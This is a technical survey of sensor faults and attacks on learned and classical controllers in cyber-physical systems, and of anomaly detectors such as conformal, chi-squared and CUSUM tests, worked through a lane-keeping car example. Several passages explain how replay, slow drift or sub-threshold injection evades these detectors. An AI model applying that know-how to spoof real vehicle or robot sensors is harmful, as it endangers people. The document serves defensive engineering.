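Dreamer predicts its next internal state before it takes in the next image, and the gap between the prediction and the updated state resembles a residual. However, a corrupted image also changes the memory Dreamer uses to make its next prediction. The predictions may therefore come to agree with the corrupted images, much as a conventional estimator's output follows a slow bias.

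### From camera image to command

An end-to-end network supplies no residual of its own, and a simple measure of how much the image has changed is a poor substitute.

Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They trained it further to insert a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it under eight kinds of disturbance. It kept 95 percent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 percent under the strongest blur. A brightness change altered the same images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance, so a bound based on pixel differences would wrongly rank the brightness change as more dangerous. Blur can come from a fault, such as grease on the lens, or from an attack, such as deliberate defocusing.

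*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that research on deceiving a vehicle's perception often does too little to investigate the effects on safe control. Those effects depend on timing as well as accuracy. A vehicle may still brake in time if its network misses a pedestrian in one frame, but it may not if the network misses the pedestrian for a full second.

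### Random errors and errors found by search

A random fault produces one of many possible errors, whereas an attacker can search for the worst. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a command depends equally on n inputs, each wrong by the same small amount. If the signs of the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and their combined effect grows in proportion to √n. If an attacker chooses the signs so that every error pushes the command the same way, the effect grows in proportion to n. The attacker therefore has no advantage with one position sensor, as in the lane-keeping example, but can produce an effect 100 times as large with 10,000 pixels.

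Xiong and colleagues measured the difference on 20 learned controllers. For each one, they tried 40,000 random changes to the machine's state within a set range. They then searched the same range for harmful changes using Bayesian optimization, a method that uses earlier trials to predict where failures are likely. For eight of the controllers, the table shows the share of trials that ended in a safety violation.

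| Simulated machine | Largest change | Random changes | Changes found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, trained with PPO | 0.001 | 0.41% | 5.27% |
| Hopping robot, trained with TRPO | 0.001 | 1.71% | 1.97% |
| Two-legged runner, trained with ACKTR | 0.02 | 0.90% | 14.54% |
| Four-legged robot, trained with SAC | 0.0075 | 2.82% | 14.83% |
| Humanoid robot | 0.001 | 0.38% | 2.00% |
| Pendulum | Benchmark's own range | 0.03% | 8.72% |
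| Platoon of four cars | Benchmark's own range | 0.01% | 3.82% |
| F-16 aircraft | Benchmark's own range | 0.01% | 2.60% |

The search found a higher failure rate than random errors did for all 20 controllers, with an average of 6.4 percent against 1.2 percent. The gap was small for one hopping robot and very large for the aircraft, which failed in only about four of 40,000 random trials. An engineer who tested the aircraft's controller only with random errors could easily conclude that it was safe.

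The search figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker needs only one success and the figures count every trial, including the ten random ones that start each search. The experiment is also limited evidence about sensor faults, because it changed the machine's state, not just the readings. For the walking and running robots, Xiong and colleagues also increased the range until random trials made every available controller fail, so the random rates do not estimate how often accidents would occur.

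The worst error for one network is often harmless to another. For the hopping robot, only 13 percent of the states that defeated a controller trained with one method also defeated a controller trained with PPO. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing the particular network, while a fault can occur without that knowledge.

Random and deliberate errors also had different effects in later comparisons. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) studied a central controller that guides mobile agents as they collect data from sensors. It added errors of up to 0.025 and 0.05 to the agents' reported locations and communication rates, and ran each of five trained models 100 times. Errors from a trained adversary were generally more disruptive than random ones.

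A policy that resists deliberate errors does not always resist random noise. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested driving policies with random observation errors of size 0.05. Its own policy, IGCARL, changed its commands by no more than 0.15. DARRL, an earlier policy that had resisted errors designed to exploit it, sometimes changed its commands by more than 0.2, so its Lipschitz constant L is above 4. Random tests give only a lower bound on L, because they may miss the region where the policy is steepest.

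An attacker can also search for the best moment to attack. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained attacks on driving agents to stay inactive until a safety-critical moment and then cause a side collision. These attacks altered the commands sent to the vehicle rather than its readings, and relied on an extra camera or motion sensor for timing.

### Searching for faults and attacks together

In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances in a simulation at each step and earns a reward for finding the most likely route to a failure (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). The agent needs no access to the inner workings of the system under test. An early use of the method looked for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision when a prototype collision-avoidance system was in use.

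If the disturbances x₁ to x_T are independent, the method looks for the sequence that ends in failure and has the highest probability p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T). With normally distributed noise, ten errors of 0.1 m in the same direction are far more likely than one error of 1 m and nine of zero. The search therefore tends to find moderate, persistent errors, like those a patient spoofer would inject.

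In *AST-SafeSec*, Kaloudi and Li (2023) extended the method to faults and attacks that occur together. They argue that testing for both is hard because sensor faults are random and an attack can come at any moment, including when the system has already partly failed. Their search agent acts on the system through its sensor data to find the most likely harmful paths from both normal and failed states. They tried the method on a simulated autonomous vehicle by adding a security attack to the random errors in its sensors. It found an incident caused by the two together and the most likely path to it.

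Separate safety and security tests could miss such an incident, since each would include only half of its cause. The probability of the incident is also hard to estimate, because it depends heavily on how the analyst models the attacker. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often a sensor fails, but an attacker who sees a sensor fail may strike because it has failed.

### Learned and classical controllers

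A classical controller has no special protection against false readings, as the lane-keeping car's response to a biased sensor shows. A network is more likely to behave differently from a classical controller when readings are unusual, because it may depart from the rule it followed on ordinary readings, while the classical controller keeps applying its formula.

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, compared the built-in controllers of nine simulated industrial systems with replacement networks trained by reinforcement learning. The systems included lane keeping, adaptive cruise control, a rocket landing and a steam condenser. The networks did not always do better, and in several cases they had trouble producing more than one command at a time or balancing several requirements.

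Song and colleagues also searched for failures with *falsification*. This method scores each run, with a positive score if the system meets its requirement and a negative one if it doesn't, and adjusts the inputs to lower the score. Existing search methods, mostly designed for classical controllers, were not effective enough on the learned ones. A search that finds no failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a network than for a classical controller. The inputs in these tests were outside conditions, such as the acceleration of the car ahead, so the results don't show which type of controller handles corrupted readings better.

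Combining the two types of controller often gave the best results. Of three hybrid designs, the one that switched between them according to the situation did best in most cases.

### Training against perturbed readings

A network that fails on unfamiliar readings can be trained on corrupted ones. In *adversarial training*, a second program learns to choose errors within a limit d that lower the controller's score, and the controller learns to keep its score high despite them. Other methods vary the simulator's physics during training, or penalize the network when similar readings produce very different commands. This penalty reduces the slope around the training data.

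In the broadest recent test, robust methods gave a real but limited benefit. Chen and colleagues trained controllers with 14 robust methods and six standard ones, using five training runs per method, on walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle tasks. They then tested the controllers under 220 combinations of disturbance type and strength. They group sensor noise, bias, missing feedback and deliberate attacks as "observation shift" because all of these change what the controller receives. On a scale where two fixed reference scores for each task are set to 0 and 100, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew.

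The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it worked best. One method designed for changes in the physics also performed best under delays, and one designed for false observations also performed best under altered commands. When several disturbances acted together, the strongest robust methods fell below half their normal score, which is worrying for a system that may face a fault and an attack at the same time.

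Robust training also has drawbacks. In the data-harvesting study, the smoothed policy did slightly worse than the ordinary one when there was no noise and slightly better when there was. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a controller that reacts less to a false reading also reacts less to a true one, such as the first sign of a gust. Training a second program as the adversary can also be unstable. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), which is about small drones keeping their distance when satellite navigation is poor, describes earlier work that avoided this instability by calculating the harmful errors with a formula.

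A controller can also score well on a task while behaving unsafely. Chen and colleagues found that two methods both reached 99.6 percent performance on a simulated drawer-opening task. The method that included safety costs in its training kept the robot's joints within their allowed limits in 84 percent of runs, while the one trained only on varied physics never did.

Another option is to leave the controller unchanged and add protection around it. Xiong and colleagues trained a detector on the harmful states their search had found, and a second controller that takes over when the detector flags one. Together, the two prevented 82.6 to 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the controller being protected, and changed the average score by 5.78 percent. This protection isn't guaranteed, partly because the detector was trained only on attacks the search had found.

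## What can a sample-based detector catch?

Engineers can detect a bad reading by comparing it with readings from normal operation. They call this anomaly detection, novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection, and they use the names loosely. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos's *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* presented a method as out-of-distribution detection, and close variants of it later appeared as detectors of "adversarial examples" and of "dataset shifts". The families of detection methods also overlap. This method scores each camera image by how much it differs from normal ones, then feeds the scores into a statistical test that accumulates evidence over time.

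A *sample-based detector* scores a new reading, or a short window of readings, by its distance from stored or generated examples of normal operation. It accepts anything close to those examples.

### Turning normal examples into a score

The engineer first records examples of normal operation and chooses a way to measure how far a new reading is from them. While the system runs, the detector computes this distance for each new reading and raises an alarm if it is unusually large.

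A *nearest-neighbour score* adds up the distances from a new reading to the k closest stored examples. Suppose the lane-keeping car has stored four normal readings, −0.10, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.31 m, and k is 2. A new reading of 0.05 m scores 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13, while a reading of 1 m scores 0.69 + 0.85 = 1.54.

Comparing each new input with its nearest stored examples works well for single numbers but is slow for images. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) reports that scoring an image against the 10 nearest of 8,160 stored images took about two seconds, while the camera delivered a new image every 50 milliseconds.

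A trained network can replace the stored examples. An *autoencoder* compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. If it was trained only on normal images, it usually reconstructs normal images well and unusual ones badly, so the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction can serve as the score. A *variational* autoencoder maps each image to a probability distribution over codes, so it can sample several codes and produce a slightly different reconstruction from each.

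Another type of network, deep support vector data description (SVDD), learns to map all normal examples close to one central point, and an image's score is its distance from that point. In the 2022 tests, scoring an image took about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 31 milliseconds for ten autoencoder reconstructions. Both were fast enough for the camera.

### How large is too large?

*Inductive conformal anomaly detection* uses normal data to set the alarm threshold. The engineer splits the data into two parts. The first, the *proper training set*, supplies the stored neighbours or trains the network. The second, the *calibration set*, contains n further normal examples, whose scores α₁, …, αₙ the engineer computes in advance. When a new reading arrives with score α, Cai and Koutsoukos compute its *p-value* as the share of calibration scores that are at least as large:

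p = (number of αᵢ ≥ α) / n

A small p-value means that few normal examples were as strange as the new reading. The detector raises an alarm when p falls below a chosen level ε.

A common version of the formula also counts the new reading itself:

p = (1 + number of αᵢ ≥ α) / (n + 1)

With this version, the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ ε, and the chance that a normal reading sets it off is at most ε. The proof assumes only that the new reading and the calibration examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it falls in the top fraction ε is at most ε. Independent readings from the same distribution are exchangeable.

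The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, so it doesn't show that the detector can catch real disturbances. If the detector gave every reading a random score, its false-alarm rate would still be at most ε, but it would catch real disturbances no more often than it raised false alarms.

The size of the calibration set limits how low ε can go. With 99 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100 = 0.01, so a detector with a lower ε would never raise an alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.002, or 1/500, needs at least 499 scores. Even that rate is high for a control loop. The lane-keeping car takes ten readings a second, so it would have a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Reducing this to one an hour, or one in 36,000 readings, would take at least 35,999 scores.

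Without the extra 1, the formula gives a p-value of zero to any reading that scores higher than all 99 calibration examples. One normal reading in 100 will score that high, so the detector would have a false-alarm rate of 0.01 even if the engineer had set ε to 0.002.

### Why consecutive readings strain the guarantee

Readings from a control loop are rarely exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. In the lane-keeping example, the estimator predicts half the previous reading, so

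yₖ₊₁ = 0.5yₖ + rₖ₊₁

where r is the residual. Consecutive readings therefore have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the detector scores each reading by its distance from zero, with ε = 0.01, which puts the alarm threshold at about 0.6 m. If one normal reading exceeds the threshold, the next has about a 10 percent chance of exceeding it on the same side, not 1 percent. The long-run rate may still be close to 1 percent, but the false alarms come in clusters.

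Calibration data have the same problem. The car can collect 499 readings in 50 seconds, but they all come from one stretch of road in one kind of weather. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled their recorded images before splitting them, which makes the training and calibration sets alike but can't make a later drive resemble either set.

They also wanted to combine several p-values, since an alarm based on a single image is often false. But they found that if they applied the usual test to a stream of images, its evidence would keep growing even if every image was normal. So with the autoencoder, they generated several reconstructions of the same image and computed a p-value for each reconstruction. In 2020, they stated that these p-values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 for normal images. Cai and Koutsoukos corrected this claim in 2022, because all the reconstructions depend on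 the same image and don't come from the distribution behind the calibration set.

The SVDD detector uses a short sliding window, typically 10 to 20 images, whose p-values may not be independent. The false-alarm rates of the complete detectors are therefore experimental results and lack the guarantee that applies to a single exchangeable reading.

### Tests on driving tasks

The main test used an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car travels at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle about 100 m ahead. One network uses camera images to estimate the distance, and a learned controller applies the brakes. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the system in little or no rain, then made the rain heavier. The rain changed only the images, not the tyres or brakes. In one run, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m, and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

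They also tested the detectors on a simulated attack in which black lines painted on the road mislead an end-to-end driving network. In 2022, they added real recordings from a Ford test vehicle, from which a network had to estimate changes in the car's heading.

| Test | Normal examples | Unfamiliar examples | False alarms | Missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, simulated | 10,200 images with little or no rain | Heavier rain | 0 to 2 of 108 runs | 0 or 1 of 92 runs | 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.0 s) |
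| End-to-end driving, simulated | 633 images of unpainted road | Painted lines | No count given | 0 of 105 runs | No figure given |
| Ford recordings | 4,445 images from a cloudy drive on freeways and bridges | A sunny drive through residential streets | 0 of 50 sequences | 0 or 1 of 50 sequences | 10 to 16 frames (1.4 to 2.3 s) |

These error rates are low, but the tests were fairly easy. The two Ford drives differed in both weather and road type. In the braking test, Cai and Koutsoukos searched for alarm settings that gave short delays and few false alarms. They don't mention using separate runs for this search, so new runs might give worse results.

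The 0.9-second delay also matters because the car in the braking test travels about 24 m in that time at its starting speed. The delay was partly due to the gradual increase in rain, which meant that the first images that counted as unfamiliar looked almost normal. For the same reason, the scores of normal and unfamiliar images overlapped. Even after the detector combined several p-values for each image, the overlap was about 32 percent for the autoencoder, and only the test that accumulates evidence from image to image brought false alarms close to zero. Slow sensor drift may be harder to detect, because it changes the readings more gently than the rain changed the images.

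A detector can react to unfamiliar details that don't affect the controller. In one normal run, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign badly, and the p-values fell until the car had passed it. Cai and Koutsoukos reduced such effects by giving more weight to the pixels that most influenced the driving network's output. Detection then took somewhat longer, with a delay of 21 to 24 frames for the autoencoder in the braking test.

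### Adding the network's output

An attacker can sometimes change a network's output a lot by altering an image so slightly that it still looks normal. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents a detector designed for this case. Its network estimates the distance to the car ahead and uses this estimate to rebuild the image. If an altered image shows a nearby car but the network estimates a long distance, the rebuilt image shows a distant car. The difference between the two images produces a high score.

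They tested the detector on the same braking task. The attack adjusted the pixels of each image to push the distance estimate towards 100 m, and in one run the estimate was wrong by almost 20 m. The detector raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs and detected all 100 attacks. The average detection delay was between one and nine frames, or less than half a second.

However, the attack had direct access to the pixels, and Cai and colleagues note that it may not be possible in the physical world. It also was not designed to fool the detector. Cai and colleagues did not compare their detector with one that used only the images, so the test can't show how much the network's output helped.

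A later study, *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021), concluded that using the output brought no significant improvement over methods that use only the input. It tested the same kind of network on three unfamiliar situations. The detector caught heavy rain and a lead vehicle of double size in every run. In the third situation, the car and the weather were ordinary but the distance was new, because the training images had included no distances between 15 and 45 m. The detector missed 11 to 14 of 50 of these runs. Giving more weight to the pixels that mattered for the distance estimate reduced the misses to two or three, but increased the false alarms in 50 normal runs from none to three or four.

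### The lane-keeping car

None of these experiments included a drifting sensor, a frozen sensor or a replay attack, but the lane-keeping example can show what would happen. Suppose the detector scores each reading by its distance from zero, the centre of the normal readings, and has 499 calibration scores with ε = 0.002. It then raises an alarm when a reading is further from zero than every calibration reading, typically beyond about 0.7 m.

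If the sensor suddenly starts reading 1 m too far to the right, the first reading has an 89 percent chance of setting off the alarm, and there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one of the first two will. An alarm at that point leaves about half a second before the car crosses the line. The detector has little time to catch the jump, because feedback soon brings the reading back to its set point. After 0.4 seconds each new reading has only a 4 percent chance of setting off the alarm, and after a second the chance is back to 0.2 percent, as in normal driving. The system must therefore keep the alarm on after the readings have recovered.

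If the same bias builds up over five seconds, the average reading shifts by only 0.08 m, and the chance of an alarm at each reading rises from 0.2 to about 0.3 percent. Over the full five seconds, the detector has about a 15 percent chance of raising an alarm, compared with almost 10 percent in normal driving, so an operator would have little reason to take such an alarm seriously.

Replayed readings pass because they are normal examples, provided the attacker recorded them in the same conditions as the calibration data. The guarantee then limits the chance of an alarm to 0.2 percent per reading, however good the score is. The switch from live to recorded readings is unlikely to produce a visible jump, because the difference between two unrelated normal readings has a standard deviation of 0.33 m, compared with 0.23 m for two consecutive ones.

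A frozen sensor is also hard to catch with a distance score, because a reading stuck at zero gets the lowest possible score. Scoring windows of several readings doesn't necessarily help. A window of ten zeros lies in the middle of the normal windows and is closer to its neighbours than most normal windows are to theirs. To catch the fault, the engineer would have to score how much the readings in a window vary. Healthy readings keep changing, so ten identical ones would stand out.

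An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can avoid detection by keeping every reading below it. For example, a steady false reading of 0.6 m doesn't set off the alarm, but it makes the controller move the car 0.15 m to the left at every step, and the car crosses the line after about 0.7 seconds. Scoring whole windows of readings instead of single readings would make this attack harder, since normal readings rarely stay near 0.6 m for long, but the attacker could respond with a smaller or more varied signal.

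| Disturbance | Chance of an alarm at each reading | Does the detector catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | – |
| Sensor fault: sudden 1 m bias | 89% at first, 0.2% after one second | Usually, but only at the start |
| Sensor fault: noise of 1 m | 52% | Yes |
| Sensor fault: slow drift | 0.3% | Rarely |
| Sensor fault: frozen at zero | 0% | No, unless the score measures variation |
| Spoofing | As for a bias or drift of the same shape | Only if the false position jumps |
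| Replay | 0.2% | No |
| Data drop | No reading to score | No, but a simple timer does |
| Stealthy injection: steady 0.6 m | 0% | No |

If the computer fills the gap left by a data drop with the last value received, the detector has the same difficulty as with a frozen sensor.

### Unfamiliar, unsafe or attacked?

An alarm means that a reading is unfamiliar, which isn't the same as dangerous. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The researchers trained a small network to control the cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the cart moved very differently than in training, but the network still kept the pole upright.

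Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts danger directly. It forecasts the next five steps of a vehicle's path and calculates the smallest distance to an obstacle, less a required margin. It raises an alarm if this result, after an allowance for forecasting errors, is below zero. To set the allowance, they used *adaptive conformal prediction*, which drops the assumption of exchangeable data. The monitor has a target error rate δ, here 0.1, and adjusts its working rate δₜ after each step:

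δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

The error eₜ is 1 if the latest forecast was wrong by more than the allowance and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. An error lowers δₜ, which makes the next allowance larger. Over a long run, the share of errors approaches δ whatever the data look like, but the guarantee is weaker over a short run. With γ = 0.005, as in the experiments, the allowance is guaranteed to cover the forecast error in only about 80 percent of 200 steps, and the failures may cluster at the hardest moments, such as sharp corners.

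Lin and colleagues tested safety monitors on a simulated model car that steers through narrow corridors with 21 lidar beams. When five beams were missing, a monitor with no allowance for error predicted 48 percent of the safety violations. Adaptive conformal prediction raised this to 56 percent. Retraining the forecasting network on runs from the new conditions, including some crashes, raised it to 94 percent, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100 to 76 percent.

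The monitor would be less useful for the lane-keeping car. Lin and colleagues assume that it receives the vehicle's true position and an accurate map, even when the controller's lidar data are wrong. If the car's only position sensor had a 1 m bias, the monitor would calculate the car's distance to the line from the same false position, so the car would appear safe even as it crossed the line.

An alarm from a sample-based detector also doesn't show what caused it. According to Cai and Koutsoukos, a small p-value can come from a rare but normal example, from data unlike the training data, or from training examples that weren't independent draws from one distribution. Data unlike the training data can itself have several causes, such as an attack, heavy rain or a worn sensor.

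The painted-line test had the same limitation. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos left open how to separate the harmful attacks from the harmless ones using only the images. A line of fresh tar in the same place would probably have set off the alarm too, and its score would have been the same whether a road crew or an attacker had put it there.

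## What can a statistics-based detector catch?

A single false reading of 0.6 m can pass a sample-based detector because healthy sensors sometimes produce one, but a long run of them would be very unusual for a healthy sensor. Statistics-based detectors look for such runs by testing whether the residuals over time still follow their usual distribution.

### What normal residuals look like

For the lane-keeping car, the residual is the sum of the Kalman filter's prediction error e and the sensor noise v:

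rₖ = eₖ + vₖ

In *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021) derive the residual's mean and covariance when the model is correct and the noise is normally distributed. Both terms of the residual are independent and average zero, so the residual also averages zero and its covariance is Σᵣ = CΣₑCᵀ + Σᵥ, where Σₑ and Σᵥ are the covariances of e and v. For the car, both variances are 0.02 m², which gives the standard deviation of 0.2 m found earlier.

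Normal residuals are also uncorrelated in time. The car's prediction error changes from step to step as

eₖ₊₁ = 0.5eₖ − 0.5vₖ + wₖ

so the average product of two successive residuals is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0. This is true of any correctly tuned Kalman filter. If one residual helped to predict the next, the filter could use it to predict better, but its gain already gives the best possible predictions.

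A detector can therefore test the mean, the variance or the correlation of the residuals. All three tests rely on the model. A heavy load or a steady crosswind can also change the residuals, even when the sensor is healthy and nobody is attacking.

### The chi-squared test and CUSUM

The *chi-squared test* measures the size of the last l residuals relative to their normal covariance:

gₖ = Σ rᵢᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ rᵢ, summed over i = k − l + 1, …, k

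With m sensors, g normally follows a chi-squared distribution with ml degrees of freedom and mean ml. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. For one sensor and one residual, g is r²/0.04, and a false-alarm rate of one in 500 sets the threshold at 9.55, so the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 0.62 meters in either direction.

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations that point the same way. For the lane-keeping car, a one-sided version is

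Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ/0.2 − κ)

with an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance κ pulls the sum back towards zero in normal driving. To catch a shift of a known size, the designer sets κ to half that shift.

The average number of steps before an alarm is the *average run length*, and the false-alarm rate is 1 divided by its value in normal operation. As *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) explains, the chi-squared threshold follows directly from the distribution, but CUSUM has no such formula. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) approximates the sum by a Markov chain, a model that moves between a limited number of values, and uses this to tune CUSUM to a chosen false-alarm rate. For a quick estimate, the statistician David Siegmund's approximation is enough:

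average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the residual's average shift in standard deviations minus κ, and b = h + 1.166.

### Jumps and drifts in the lane-keeping car

When the position sensor suddenly starts reading 1 m too far to the right, the first residual averages 1 m, or five standard deviations. The single-residual test has a 97 percent chance of raising an alarm at once. The filter adapts to the false readings, so the average residual halves at every step, to 0.5 m and then 0.25 m. If the detector raises no alarm on the first two residuals, it will probably miss the jump.

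A drift of 0.02 m a step is much harder to catch. The filter lags slightly behind the sensor, so the residual's average settles at 0.04 m, or 0.2 standard deviations. The single-residual test then raises an alarm about once in 410 steps, compared with once in 500 without drift. A version that tests only for drift to the right does a little better, raising an alarm about once in 270 steps.

For CUSUM, a shift of 0.2 gives κ = 0.1, and one false alarm in 500 steps gives h ≈ 11.9. By Siegmund's formula, the average delay is about 84 steps. If the drift continues that long, the bias reaches about 1.7 m. The car crossed the line after 4.7 seconds, nearly four seconds before the alarm. These figures assume that the sum starts at zero, and they ignore the few steps the residual takes to reach its new average. A two-sided detector needs two sums, each with half the false alarms, and takes about 111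 steps.

If the drift stops at 1 m after five seconds, as in the earlier example, the residual's average returns to zero. The sum then tends to fall, and the alarm may never sound.

CUSUM tuned for a slow drift is also poor at catching a sudden jump. The 1 m jump adds a total of about 10 to the sum, less than the threshold of 11.9, so an alarm depends on noise or on the sum's value before the jump. Engineers can run both tests together, but they must then split the allowed false-alarm rate between the two tests.

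CUSUM helps detect a steady false reading of 0.6 m. After the first step, the residual stays at 0.3 m, which is too small for the single-residual test to detect. The CUSUM sum passes its threshold at about the eighth false reading, 0.7 seconds after the first, at about the time the car reaches the line.

### Variance and correlation

When the sensor freezes at zero, the filter soon predicts zero and every residual becomes zero. An upper-tail test raises an alarm only when residuals are too large, so it misses the freeze, but a test for too little variation catches it.

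The variance test calculates the sample variance s² of the last n residuals around their own average. In normal operation, (n − 1)s²/0.04 has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten residuals and a false-alarm rate of one in 500 windows, split equally between the two tails, the limits on this quantity are about 1.15 and 27.9. The detector raises an alarm if the standard deviation in the window falls below 0.07 m or rises above 0.35 m. Overlapping windows share residuals, so false alarms come in clusters.

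A frozen sensor sets off this alarm within 11 steps, once the whole window is constant. Subtracting the window's average matters if the sensor freezes at 0.2 m instead. The residuals are then all 0.1 m, so their variance is zero even though the sum of their squares is not unusually small. The alarm comes after about one second, and the car reaches the line after about two.

An upper-tail test can miss an attacker who replaces each sensor reading with zero, because g then falls to zero. Koley and colleagues argue that false data always raises the average of g, which would make upper-tail tests sufficient, but their proof assumes that the false signal is independent of the sensor noise. Replacing a reading with zero breaks this assumption, because it is equivalent to adding a signal that cancels the reading's noise.

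The correlation test compares each residual with the one τ steps earlier:

ρ(τ) = Σ rₖrₖ₋τ / Σ rₖ²

With N normal residuals, ρ is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√N. For a false-alarm rate of one in 500, the limit is 3.09/√N, or 0.31 for 100 residuals. If interference raises the sensor noise to 1 m, successive residuals have a correlation of −0.24, because the filter now gives the sensor too much weight. The correlation test usually misses this fault because the value stays within the limit, and collecting the 100 residuals takes ten seconds. The variance test would catch it much sooner. Correlation is more useful for detecting repeating patterns. If someone loops a five-second recording, the residuals repeat almost exactly every 50 steps, but a recording played only once passes the test.

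| Disturbance | Average effect on the residuals | Single-residual test | CUSUM tuned for drift | Variance test, ten residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden 1 m bias | 5 standard deviations, then halves each step | 97% at the first reading | Uncertain | Often |
| Drift of 0.02 m a step | Shift of 0.2 standard deviations | About once in 410 steps | After about 84 steps | No |
| Noise of 1 m | Standard deviation rises to 1.16 m | 59% at each reading | Yes | Yes |
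| Frozen at zero | All zero | No | No | Within 11 steps |
| Frozen at 0.2 m | All 0.1 m | No | After about 30 steps | Within 11 steps |
| Replay, played once | Normal after the switch | No | No | No |

As before, each row applies to both an accident and an attack that produces the same readings.

### Testing the scores of a neural model

When engineers have no equations for the plant, a neural network can make the prediction. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe detectors that score data by the network's prediction or reconstruction error. These errors need not have a normal distribution or a known variance, so the chi-squared thresholds may be wrong. Two kinds of test don't assume either.

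The first is a *martingale*, which works like a gambler betting against the claim that everything is normal. The detector turns each score into a p-value, as a sample-based detector does, and multiplies its stake by a factor that is high when p is low:

Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ × 0.5/√pₖ, starting from M₀ = 1

If normal p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1, and the chance that M ever reaches 500 is at most one in 500. Four p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the stake by 5 each time, taking it to 625. In normal operation the stake usually shrinks by about 18 percent a step, so after a long quiet period it takes many low p-values to recover. A common remedy is to restart the stake at 1 whenever it falls below that, much as CUSUM restarts at zero. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 500 steps between false alarms.

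Cai and Koutsoukos used a mixture of such bets to combine the p-values of their camera images. They found that the weak point is the requirement of independence. The residuals of an accurate model meet this requirement better than raw readings do, because the model has removed most of the dependence between successive readings.

The other kind, a *two-sample test*, compares a recent window of scores with a large reference set. One example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 50 recent residuals, a much larger reference set and a false-alarm rate of one in 500, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds about 0.26. A frozen sensor with residuals of zero gives D = 0.5, so this test catches it easily, while the betting test above would miss it because a zero error counts as an excellent prediction. But the slow drift gives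 a gap of only about 0.08, and the test would need a window of about 540 residuals to have about an even chance of detecting it.

### Alarms that come too late

A low threshold catches disturbances early but raises more false alarms. For the drifting position sensor, Siegmund's formula gives these figures:

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay before detection | Bias when the alarm sounds |
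|---|---|---|
| 15.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 0.9 m |
| 50 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 1.7 m |
| 1 hour | 28 seconds | 5.6 m |

Only the first setting detects the drift, on average, by the time the car reaches the line, but it also raises a false alarm every 15 seconds, which no driver would accept.

Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose adjusting the detector's setting to the situation. A car 50 m from an obstacle needs a faster alarm than one 200 m away, and more false alarms are acceptable while the danger lasts. Their detector estimates the earliest time the system could become unsafe, then looks up a CUSUM setting that should detect an attack by then.

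Akowuah and Kong tested their detector on about 2.5 hours of recordings from a passenger car, with 20 readings a second. A neural network predicted each sensor's value from sensors that normally move together, such as wheel speed and engine speed. Their version of CUSUM adds the absolute residual and subtracts a drift parameter λ, which serves the same purpose as κ. They altered the recordings to imitate six attacks, each lasting ten seconds.

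| Simulated attack | Delay with λ = 0.2 | Delay with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value added | 0.30 s | 1.40 s |
| Reading set to a fixed value | 1.31 s | 3.13 s |
| Gradual change | 1.57 s | 2.56 s |
| True and false readings alternate | 0.30 s | 1.54 s |
| Readings delayed by ten seconds | 2.21 s | 2.76 s |
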